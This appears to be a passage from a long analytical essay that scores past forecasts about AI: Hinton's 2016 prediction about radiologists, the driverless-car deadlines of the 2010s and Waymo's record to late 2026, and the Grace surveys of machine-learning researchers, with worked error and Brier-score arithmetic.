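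However, AI probably did not cause much of the recent growth. Half of radiologists did not use it in 2024, and an ageing population and wider health insurance would have raised demand anyway. The growth may also be too slow to protect jobs if the tools improve. Langlotz estimated task by task that AI could cut the hours needed by 33% in five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. The largest savings come from software that drafts reports and from letting AI clear normal mammograms and X-rays without a radiologist. He thought that rising volumes would more than make up for this. But if all imaging doubled every ten years, it would grow by 41% in five, and radiologists would still have about 5% fewer hours of work (0.67 × 1.41 ≈ 0.95). Langlotz did not model the growth in volume, and he regards his estimate of the savings as the upper end of what is likely. His conclusion that job losses are unlikely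 within five years depends on imaging volumes continuing to grow, and he concedes that they may not.

Adoption has been slow partly because each tool covers so little. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to get help with an ordinary day's work. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American scans. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a demonstration in which a fracture detector found a break in one forearm bone but missed a break an inch away in the other, because its makers had not trained it on that second bone. In *Premature Autopsy*, Wachter adds that a hospital may pay tens of thousands of dollars a year for each product, and that regulatory approval for each new use can cost the developer more than $1 million.

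This limit may not last. In September 2026 *Science* published a paper on a general-purpose imaging model from Alibaba, according to 快科技's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026). If such models work outside the hospitals that helped build them, Langlotz's argument about the 20,000 diagnoses will be much weaker.

Even with a good general model, a doctor would still have to sign the reading. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves software that assists a doctor if it matches products already on sale, but makers of software that works alone must also show that it rejects any image it cannot read reliably. One of the few products to pass, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is limited to adults not already diagnosed with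 such damage and rejects pictures with glare or poor focus. Many malpractice insurers do not cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, since a faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

Some hospital managers think these rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who heads New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could replace a great many radiologists immediately. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this. If Katz is right, the forecasters of 2016 misjudged regulation more than the technology. But the drop in accuracy from one hospital to another suggests that the rules also address a real weakness, at least in most of the products on sale.

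The last difficulty is that a doctor with a good program doesn't always do better than a doctor alone. The FDA approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998. By 2010 American radiologists used it on about 74% of mammograms, encouraged by the extra $7 per scan that Medicare paid. Early trials had been promising, but in one large comparison of ordinary clinics, the seven that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, breast specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers in a set of films, while a separate group who didn't see them found 68%. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, apparently because doctors took the absence of a mark as reassurance.

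When Obermeyer and Emanuel wrote in 2016 that an algorithm could stand in for a second radiologist, the evidence on the software then in use was against them. Their claim first found support in 2023, with the first Swedish results. The newer networks are more accurate, and the Swedish researchers also used them differently, to decide how many people should look at each scan as well as to mark the image. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist in Pennsylvania, told Wachter that most other tools are like a passenger who keeps pointing out hazards, when he wants someone to take the wheel.

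### Did the forecast put students off?

There is some evidence that forecasts of replacement reduced the number of people training in radiology. Wachter reports that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of the residency places in 2020, although the specialty had always been highly competitive. He attributes the drop to students who thought the career too risky. By 2024 the number of American students choosing radiology had nearly doubled. A radiology resident wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that at least a few people they knew had chosen other careers because of such predictions, and Langlotz recalled in 2019 that the predictions had made medical students hesitate.

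None of this isolates the effect of Hinton's remark. Several prominent people made similar predictions in the same year, and students also respond to pay and job advertisements, which Wachter credits for the recovery. The 41% is the share of places that went to American graduates, so it doesn't show how many places stayed empty. If fear of AI was the main influence, it is also hard to explain why students returned while AI was improving quickly.

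If the forecast discouraged students from becoming radiologists, the effect on supply would take years to appear. After medical school, a radiologist needs a year of general medicine, four years of residency and usually a year or two of further training, so a student put off in 2020 would be missing from hospitals only from about 2026. Any such losses would have added to the present shortage and made the forecast look more mistaken than it was to anyone judging it by vacancies.

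If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and admitted no trainees after 2016, the five classes that finished residency between 2022 and 2026 would not exist. At no more than 1,208 places a year, the country would have up to about 6,000 fewer doctors, and it was already advertising for 7,469.

### Hinton's correction

Hinton has revised the forecast at least three times. In 2023 he said deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, according to *The New Republic*. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, as AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

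Hinton gave his fullest explanation in June 2026, in an interview with the technology publication Big Technology, transcribed as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He agreed that he had been "way early". He now thought that cheaper readings lead to more scans, so radiologists can become more productive without their number falling. He also admitted that he had known too little about the job. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student who did not particularly like people and had found a post in which he only interpreted scans.

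The table scores the 2016 statement as of December 2026.

| Claim | Meaning | Outcome | Error (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better within five years | One disease, on a test collection | Happened in 2017 | about +4 | at least 4 |
| Better within five years | The full range of scans, in ordinary hospitals | Not shown | −5 or worse | at most 0.5 |
| "It might be 10 years" | The full range of scans, in ordinary hospitals | Not shown | just below 0, and falling | just below 1 |
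| Stop training radiologists | Hospitals will need fewer | They needed more | no date given | none |

If Hinton meant only image analysis, as he said in his 2025 defence, then radiologists' work with patients and colleagues doesn't count against his forecast. But the five-year date was still too early for image analysis in general, and the defence doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, because hospitals train them for the whole job. It also fits poorly with his account a year later, when he said he had predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. That is a forecast about actual use, and a stronger claim than the one he made on stage in 2016.

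He was therefore wrong on both. On ability he was early by at least five years, though the gap between his forecast and the facts is closing. On use, the change went in the opposite direction from his forecast for a whole decade. Wachter, who agrees with the direction of the forecast, thinks hospitals may need fewer radiologists, but over several decades. Hinton still thinks that AI will end up reading nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases. When the interviewer asked whether there would then be more or fewer radiologists than today, he said he wasn't sure.

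## Driverless cars: forecasts that missed in both directions

A program that finds tumours can leave the rest of the work to a radiologist, but a driverless car has nobody on board to handle what it can't. Forecasters in the 2010s therefore expected these cars to replace the whole occupation of driving at once, but the dates they predicted passed without this happening. Around 2020 opinion became more sceptical, and some of the sceptics were also wrong.

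Most of these forecasts use a scale of driving automation from SAE, an engineering standards body. A Level 4 car drives with nobody ready to take the wheel, but only under set conditions, such as within one city or in fair weather. A Level 5 car does so without those limits. The software in such cars learns much of how to drive from recorded driving, though engineers also write rules for it.

### The deadlines of the 2010s

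*Dude, where's my self-driving car?* (Hawkins, 2024) and *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) list most of the best-known dates. The later Musk entries come from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has reviewed such promises every January since 2019.

| Speaker and year | Statement | Due | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2013 | Tesla will be making self-driving cars | 2016 | Sales claim | Missed |
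| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | His 11-year-old son will never need a driving licence | 2020, when the son turned 16 | Goal | Missed |
| Wang Jing, Baidu, 2015 | Baidu will sell self-driving cars in China | 2020 | Sales claim | Missed |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | "A majority" of Lyft trips will be in fully driverless cars | 2021 | Forecast | Missed; Lyft closed its own project in 2021 |
| General Motors | Mass production of cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2019 | Product plan | Missed |
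| Ford | The same | 2021 | Product plan | Missed |
| Musk, April 2019 | "One million robo-taxis" on the road | 2020 | Sales claim | There were none |
| Musk, 2019 | Tesla will make a car without steering wheel or pedals in "probably two years" | 2021 | Product plan | About five years late |
| Musk, July 2020 | Level 5 | 2020 | Sales claim | Missed |
| Musk, December 2020 | Full autonomy | 2021 | Sales claim | Missed |
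| Musk, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Company target | A month later he spoke of doubling a fleet of about 30 |

Only Zimmer was clearly forecasting what would happen in a market. Urmson was describing what he wanted his team to achieve, and he took the year from his son's age. The manufacturers were announcing products, and companies that need investors have reasons to name early dates. But outsiders repeated the same dates. Rinehart notes that Business Insider expected 10 million autonomous vehicles on the road by 2020, and that the World Economic Forum estimated in 2016 that driverless vehicles would bring $3.1 trillion in benefits to society by 2021. The Forum's white paper *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) projected a more gradual path.

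Zimmer's forecast has an error of −5 years or worse and a ratio of 0.5 or lower, and both are still getting worse. Musk's 2019 forecasts are harder to score because he made more than one claim. Hawkins quotes him as promising over a million Teslas "with full self-driving hardware" by the middle of 2020, a promise Tesla could have literally met without any of the cars driving themselves.

Brooks listed about twenty forecasts by executives, as they stood in March 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) reported that all twelve that had come due had failed. Five years later eighteen had come due, and Brooks (2026) found in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none had come true, even late. He is a strict judge, who does not count a car as self-driving if remote staff can help it. But most of the executives were also promising a car that a family could buy and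 send anywhere, whereas the driverless cars of 2026 are mostly taxis that a company owns and operates in selected cities.

Tesla has come closest to selling the family version, but it is still late. *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026), a paper on privately owned driverless cars that join a taxi fleet, cites two recent news reports. Electrek reported in October 2026 that Tesla had postponed unsupervised driving to the second quarter of 2027, when it would be available only inside the company's robotaxi zones. The Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla had opened sales of its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to "select" customers. Todd Litman, a transport analyst, thinks cars able to drive anywhere may be on sale and legal in some places by the late 2020s (*Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, 2026). If so, Urmson's goal will have taken at least twice as long as he hoped.

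### What a demonstration can't show

The forecasters had seen very fast progress. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a 142-mile desert race for driverless vehicles. None of the 15 entrants finished, and the best covered about seven miles. A Stanford car won the same contest the next year. In 2007 DARPA moved it to a 60-mile urban course, where the cars had to obey traffic laws and merge with other vehicles. Google hired members of the Stanford team in 2009. In 2015 its project, later the company Waymo, reported a ride on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Extending that trend to 2020 would have given a forecast much like Urmson's.

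A finished course shows that a car can drive, but hardly anything about how often it fails. According to the Waymo study that Rinehart quotes, human drivers have about 2.80 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or one every 357,000 miles. Imagine a car that has one every 1,000 miles. It is more than 350 times as dangerous as a person, yet it would complete a 60-mile course without such a crash 94% of the time. (Some demonstrations showed even less. A former Tesla engineer testified that he had helped to stage the company's 2016 video of a car driving itself, and that the car had crashed.)

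Rare failures are also slow to find and fix. A small test fleet will quickly meet a problem that occurs every thousand miles, but it may take years to meet one that occurs every million miles. There are a great many of these rare problems, and each needs its own correction. Engineers call this the "long tail of 9s", since going from 99% to 99.9% reliable can take as much work as everything before it, and so can each further nine.

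The known failures vary widely. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless unit. The car braked after hitting her, but it did not detect that she was underneath and dragged her as it tried to pull over. Cruise corrected that behaviour in all 950 of its cars with a software update. Such updates are quick to install, but someone has to discover the fault first.

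Some faults appear only in a large fleet, so small tests miss them. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. Staff could handle these requests during small power cuts. On 20 December 2025 a large part of San Francisco lost power, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stopped cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended its service in the city.

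### How many miles make a proof

The number of miles needed to show that a car is safer than human drivers depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose that crashes strike at random at a constant rate. If a car were only as good as a person, its chance of driving m million miles with no injury crash would be

e^(−2.80m).

For that chance to fall to 5%, a usual threshold for ruling out luck, m has to be

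ln(20) ÷ 2.80 ≈ 1.07.

A car therefore has to cover about 1.1 million miles without an injury crash, or about 1.7 million miles if it has one. Waymo's rate in the study was 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car would have about a five-in-six chance of covering 1.7 million miles with no more than one.

A car that is only slightly better than human drivers needs far more miles. If its true rate is 20% below the human rate, it has to drive about 19 million miles to have even a 50% chance of passing, because random variation can easily hide the difference.

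For deaths, the distances are much larger. Rinehart puts American road deaths in 2023 at nearly 41,000, which is about 1.3 per 100 million miles, since Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At that rate, the same formula requires about 230 million miles with no deaths, and a car that is 20% safer than human drivers would need about 4 billion miles to show it. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, 4 billion miles would take more than thirty years.

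The calculation is also too favorable, because it treats all the miles as if one unchanging car had driven them. Companies revise the software all the time, so some of the miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, makes this point about Waymo's own statistics in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

A car company has to collect much of its evidence on public roads, whereas weather centres can do all their testing safely on past data. The company can replay recorded traffic, but the other drivers in the recording won't react to anything its car does differently. One bad failure on the road can end the programme, as nearly happened to Cruise in 2023. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

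### The swing to pessimism

Uber gave away its driverless unit in December 2020, along with $400 million in cash. Lyft closed its project the following year, and Ford and Volkswagen had abandoned their joint venture, Argo AI, by the end of 2022. In January 2021 Brooks wrote that the industry was "still a long, long way" from a profitable driverless taxi service. He mentioned that Waymo had aimed for 100 rides a week by the end of 2020.

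Sam Anthony, who had co-founded a driverless-car company that failed, wrote in 2022 that the industry was selling a vision it should know was "never going to come to pass". In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. Hawkins wrote the same year that the cars were "stuck" in small areas, and that they might reach 99.9% of a human driver's ability but never 100%.

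The pessimistic forecasts are harder to score than the optimistic ones because hardly any of them gave a date. Not everyone shared the pessimism, and investment in the industry peaked at $12.5 billion in 2021, when the mood was supposedly at its lowest. But the columnist had judged the whole industry by one company's trouble. California had suspended Cruise, while Waymo kept running and was giving 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024. Hawkins's account of the 2010s forecasts is sound, and his remark about the cars being stuck fairly described where they operated at the time, but its hint about what would come next was wrong within months. Waymo's weekly rides doubled between May and August 2024 and reached 250,000 in April 2025.

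### Waymo in late 2026

Sataua reports that Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it serves 13 areas of the United States. By Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 82% is close to the 85% reduction in the much smaller study that Rinehart quotes. By the arithmetic above, 270 million miles is far more than enough to rule out luck for injury crashes, but only just enough for a first test on deaths, even for a fleet that has caused none.

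On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways. Six days earlier, three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, but it stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had also stopped them in May for similar reasons, then gradually resumed them from late July.

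The ban can be justified even if the safety record is accurate. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were presumably on slower streets. A low crash rate there is weak evidence that the cars can safely handle a closed lane at 65 miles an hour. Construction zones are also a good example of the long tail, since each is laid out differently and workers change the layout as they go. The corrections Waymo made after May did not fix the problem.

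The first suspension may also have slowed the company's growth. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses official state data, which show about 315,000 rides a week in June and an average of about 288,000 in July and August. In September, with the freeways open again, the figure was about 357,000, 50% more than a year earlier. Hubbard thinks the pause explains the dip, though the data can't prove it. The data do show a drawback of expansion, as 47.9% of the miles that Waymo drove in the state in the third quarter had no passenger aboard.

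Waymo has begun to take work from people in a few cities. The data firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis had 15% of the value of ride-hailing bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in August in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*. The firm Gridwise found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*). Other things changed in Los Angeles over those years, so Waymo may not be the only cause. Still, the effect runs in the direction that forecasters of the 2010s expected, which has not been true of radiologists' jobs.

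### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks ran a robotics group at MIT and founded companies that make robots. His forecasts are unusually useful to check because he gave dates when the excitement was at its height and has scored himself publicly ever since. He published his list of predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. Most are marked "NET", meaning "no earlier than" a given year. The last column of the table applies a looser standard than Brooks's and counts Waymo's service as driverless even though remote staff help the cars.

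| Event | No earlier than | Brooks's own score | If Waymo counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 or 2022 | Has still not happened | Close either way |
| Such taxis in 10 major cities | 2025 | Right | Right, by a year or so |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Right, called early | Almost certainly right |
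| A major city reserves a district for driverless cars | 2027, and by 2031 | 2027 is safe, 2031 "in grave danger" | The same |
| Taxis that stop anywhere the passenger likes, in one major city | 2032 | Open | About eight years too late |
| Driverless taxis on all streets of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | Open | Open |

(The first row has two dates because the 2021 edition of the scorecard has 2022 and the 2026 edition has 2021. Brooks says he has never altered the predictions, so this is probably a copying slip.)

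Brooks's forecast for ten cities was very accurate. Waymo operated in five at the end of 2025 and planned to double that in 2026. In January Brooks thought it had a good chance of doing so, and by November it operated in 13 areas. His original wording also required the cars to run with human drivers at other times, which Waymo's do not. None of the executives on his list was nearly as accurate.

But a "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the date given. If Brooks gives 2028 and the event happens in 2060, he counts himself right. He rarely adds a "by" date, which would make the forecast wrong if the event came later. He expects many of his dates to prove optimistic, and wrote in January 2026 that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". His record of correct calls is therefore good evidence that the executives' forecasts were too early, but weak evidence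 that he knew when things would happen.

The 2032 prediction is the one that matters for late forecasts. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted, eight years before his date. He did not mark the prediction as wrong, writing that people were still in the loop and that Waymo was less flexible than a human driver about where it stopped. A year later he complained that the car chose where to pick him up and rarely took him right to his door.

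In mid-2026 Brooks loosened the standard for another prediction. He wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the world had "changed out from under me", and that he would now count Waymo-style taxis with remote operators towards the 50 cities. That made the prediction easier to refute, but it still held, because refuting it would have required Waymo to multiply its cities about fivefold in 2027. He did not apply the looser standard to the 2032 prediction, where it would have counted against him. Under that standard, the error is 2032 − 2024 = +8 years, and the ratio of forecast to actual time is 14 ÷ 6, or about 2.3. As 2032 was only his earliest date, the error in his real expectation must have been larger.

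His remaining defence is the wording about stopping anywhere. It has some merit, but most passengers who walk half a block to a taxi would still say they had taken one. His objection about remote staff looks weaker than it did. In January 2026 he wrote that people believed the cars needed help every few miles. In the California data, cars stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles. That figure covers only stops, so it may leave out advice staff gave while a car was moving.

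Even the date of the first driverless taxi is disputed. Rinehart credits Waymo with the first driverless service open to the public, in October 2020. Three months later, Brooks wrote "No, not, no" about the same service, judging that it did not qualify.

### The driverless share of American rides

The LEAP panel, run by Murphy and colleagues, forecast something much easier to score, the percentage of American ride-hailing trips that would be in vehicles of Level 4 or above in 2027 and in 2030. The organisers supplied a baseline of 0.27% for the last quarter of 2024, all of it Waymo. The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3%. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who also worked through the Millennium Prize question, forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030.

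Mayland assumed that the share would double every year, which takes it from 0.27% to 2.2% after three years and 17.3% after six. The experts' 7.3% is 27 times the starting share, which means tripling every year for three years. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he had probably given more weight than the experts to regulation and to the physical work of expanding from city to city. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He also considered beforehand how he might be wrong. The share could end up higher if Musk turned a great many existing Teslas into driverless taxis at once, or lower if an accident led to a backlash from regulators. He noted that even one year without growth would change the result dramatically.

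No official figure exists yet for the driverless share of ride-hailing in late 2026, but it can be estimated from Waymo's growth. Waymo gave about 150,000 paid rides a week in late October 2024 and more than 500,000 in November 2026, about 3.3 times as many. The driverless share is now about 0.9% if the whole ride-hailing market stayed the same size, or about 0.7% if it grew by 10% a year. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox add a little, since their services are still small.

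| | Late 2024 | Late 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' median, as steady growth | 0.27% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Mayland, as steady growth | 0.27% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Estimate from Waymo's rides | 0.27% | 0.7–0.9% | – |

Both forecasts look too high so far, the experts' by a wide margin. On these figures Americans take about 55 million ride-hailing trips a week, so 7.3% would be about 4 million driverless trips. In the spring of 2025 Waymo gave 250,000 rides a week with around 1,500 cars, or roughly 170 per car. At that rate, 4 million rides would take about 24,000 cars, which Waymo would need on the road within a year or so. Mayland's 2.2% would take about 1.2 million rides a week, or 7,000 cars. That is possible, but Waymo's rides have grown by about 80% a year since late 2024, and its California rides grew by only 50% in the past year. At 80% growth, the share at the end of 2027 would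 be between 1.3% and 1.6%.

The experts made these forecasts in 2025, after a decade of missed deadlines, but their median for 2027 still looks several times too high. A large Tesla fleet could still make it accurate, but Tesla's latest date for unsupervised driving leaves only about half of 2027 for that.

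## The view that there is no constant bias: surveys scored question by question

Hinton's remark about radiologists and the forecasts for Go are famous because they were so wrong, but they were wrong in opposite directions, so anyone looking for a bias can find a famous case to support it. To avoid this problem, researchers can put a fixed list of questions to many specialists and score every answer, including the forgotten ones. People who think forecasters have no constant bias expect the errors on such a list to roughly cancel, or to change direction depending on when the specialists were asked. For AI, the best test is a questionnaire that one research group sent to machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

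### The 32 milestones of 2016

In May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace and her collaborators emailed 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them, or 21%, took part. Some of the questions covered 32 narrow milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Grace's team told the researchers to treat a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it would choose to. The forecasts are therefore about ability and deliberately exclude adoption.

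Each person saw only four milestones, so as few as 24 people answered some of them. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the year question). The other half estimated how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the chance question).

Patrick Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored the answers to the year question in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He could see only what laboratories had finished, and the definition gave them a year to do the work, so he checked what respondents had expected within five and a half years. Their answers implied that about nine of the 32 milestones would have come true, and he judged that ten had. The Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times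 as long, and 0.29 if every wait had been divided by 1.5. Both changes made the score worse, as we would expect if the forecasts had no overall lean.

The score is weaker evidence that the researchers knew which tasks machines would master first. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had been asked about, so 24 milestones got 10%, seven got 50% and one got 90%. Six of the ten that came true were among the 24 at 10%, and each added (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 to the total. Together they account for 4.86 of the 6.80 total, which is divided by 32 to give 0.21. The forecasts came out even because these six early successes offset four tasks that respondents had given at least a 50% chance of happening by then and that had not happened: StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry, and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice.

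Someone who gave every milestone the same chance, 9 in 32, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the researchers. Levermore used an easier baseline, shuffling the researchers' forecasts at random among the milestones, and got 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest, but he shuffled the forecasts only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

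Many of the verdicts also depend on judgment, and Levermore's 90% range for the number of milestones met ran from 7 to 15. He at first counted StarCraft as met and explaining a program's moves in a game as not met. He reversed both after readers objected, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

In June 2023 the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median forecast for each milestone with the year he thought it had happened. He counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late. (His printed dates seem to give seven early ones, counting two that missed by a year, but the balance is much the same.) Only one miss fell outside the respondents' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that a program would beat the best human players at Angry Birds by 2022, and none had.

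Smaller sets of forecasts are similarly mixed. Brundage, who had given AlphaGo a very good chance against Lee, scored his own AI forecasts for 2017 and got 0.22. He did worst where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a feeling that a subfield was fashionable. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey about 2025 was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. But respondents were too optimistic about one test, SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well AI fixes real software bugs.

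### The same questions in 2022

In the summer of 2022 Grace's team sent the questions to researchers from the same two conferences. About 740 replied, 45 of whom had also replied in 2016. Alexander scored these answers a year later and found that nine milestones had happened sooner than the median forecast, and none on time or later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

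Three of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered. A program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, including a champion of the World Series of Poker, but respondents did not expect a program good enough to win that event until 2027. Alexander dated two others to 2021 (sorting unfamiliar images into groups and writing simple Python programs), but respondents put both in 2025. Grace kept these questions so that the two surveys would match. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so read the questions as harder than they were.

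That excuse doesn't apply to the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out a few months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected these milestones to take four to ten years. OpenAI was evidently less than a year from reaching them when the survey was running, so all five were already feasible under the survey's definition.

The score of nine to nil still exaggerates the failure. The earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024, for Angry Birds, so by June 2023 no forecast could yet have proved too early, and the other 23 were still unresolved. Even so, too many milestones were reached too soon. If respondents had given every milestone a 10% chance of arriving within the first year, they would have expected about three arrivals. Six arrived, not counting the three that had already happened.

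The 2022 answers on mathematics were also far more accurate than the 2016 ones, though a count made in 2023 could not have shown this. In 2016 the median respondent expected a program to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for university students, in 2051. In 2022 the median was 2027.

### A fixed distance from today

Alexander suspects that most respondents never worked out a date and instead chose a wait based on how hard each task sounded, perhaps three years for something easy, five to ten for something harder, and fifty for something very hard. If so, they would give the same wait whenever anyone asked. Suppose a task sounds six years away. People asked in 2016 will say 2022, and people asked in 2022 will say 2028. If it happens in 2023, the first group's date will be one year too early and the second group's five years too late, though both groups reasoned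 in the same way.

One milestone was a history essay that would earn high marks at an American high school and pass a plagiarism check. In 2016 the median forecast was seven years away, in 2023. Alexander judged that AI reached the standard that year, so the error was zero. In 2022 the median forecast was three years away, in 2025, an error of +2 years. That is a third of the way from 2023, which respondents would have given if they had kept the earlier date, to 2029, which they would have given if they had kept the seven-year wait. Over all 32 milestones, the typical forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, about half the shift that Alexander's theory predicts.

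Round numbers explain part of this. The full results in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) show a median of exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones, including tasks as different as transcribing speech in a noisy room, building any Lego set, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. In Alexander's table for 2022, 16 milestones are forecast to be exactly five years away.

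For eight of the 15 tasks, the predicted wait fell from ten years in 2016 to five in 2022, so the forecast date barely moved, from 2026 to 2027. But tasks already predicted to be about five years away in 2016, such as folding laundry, were still predicted to be about five years away in 2022, so their dates slipped from about 2021 to 2027. Respondents put only six milestones less than five years away, apparently because they were reluctant to say that a hard-sounding task was closer than that. This habit caused little error in 2016, when few of the tasks were imminent, but a great deal in 2022, when several were months away.

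On this view, whether forecasts are too early or too late depends on how fast the field is moving when they are made. A forecaster who always says "five years" will be too early in a slow period and too late in a fast one, without being an optimist or a pessimist.

### How the wording changes the date

Respondents with a definite date in mind should give the same date however the question is worded. To test this, Grace's team asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2061 for all tasks and 2138 for all occupations, even though occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

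A gap of 77 years is hard to explain as a difference in meaning. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher) and then one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may make full automation seem further off than the abstract phrase "every task" does. The researchers say they don't know the cause. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey, so it wasn't an accident of the first sample.

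The year question and the chance question also gave different results. In 2016 the median respondent to the year question gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 40 years, while the median respondent to the chance question gave them 30%. For a song good enough to reach the American Top 40, the median answer to the year question was ten years, but the median answer to the chance question was only a 27.5% chance within ten years. Answers to the chance question usually implied a later date, but not always. Of the 15 milestones that respondents to the year question placed exactly ten years away, answers to the chance question were below 50% for seven, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three.

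This affects the verdict of no bias because Levermore and Alexander scored only the year question. For the essay, the 2023 forecast that proved exactly right came from roughly 20 people, half of the 42 who considered that milestone. The other half gave a 25% chance within ten years and reached 50% only at 20 years, or 2036, 13 years too late. Grace and colleagues pooled the two groups in their 2017 paper and published a forecast of 2026.

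Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years until machines can do every task, and those from North American universities gave one of 74 years. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. The regional gap makes it hard to say which experts have a constant bias, if any do.

### What the 2023 survey changed

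The third survey, in October 2023, was the largest and the first since ChatGPT came out. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues received responses from 2,778 people from six conferences and journals. They paid participants $50 each, and 15% of the people they contacted replied. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

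Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving only one year, from 2061, since 2016. The forecast for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. The narrow milestones changed much less. Of the 32, 21 got an earlier date than in 2022 and 11 got a later one, with an average shift of one year. Of the 18 milestones compared with the 2016 survey, 15 still had later dates in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in between.

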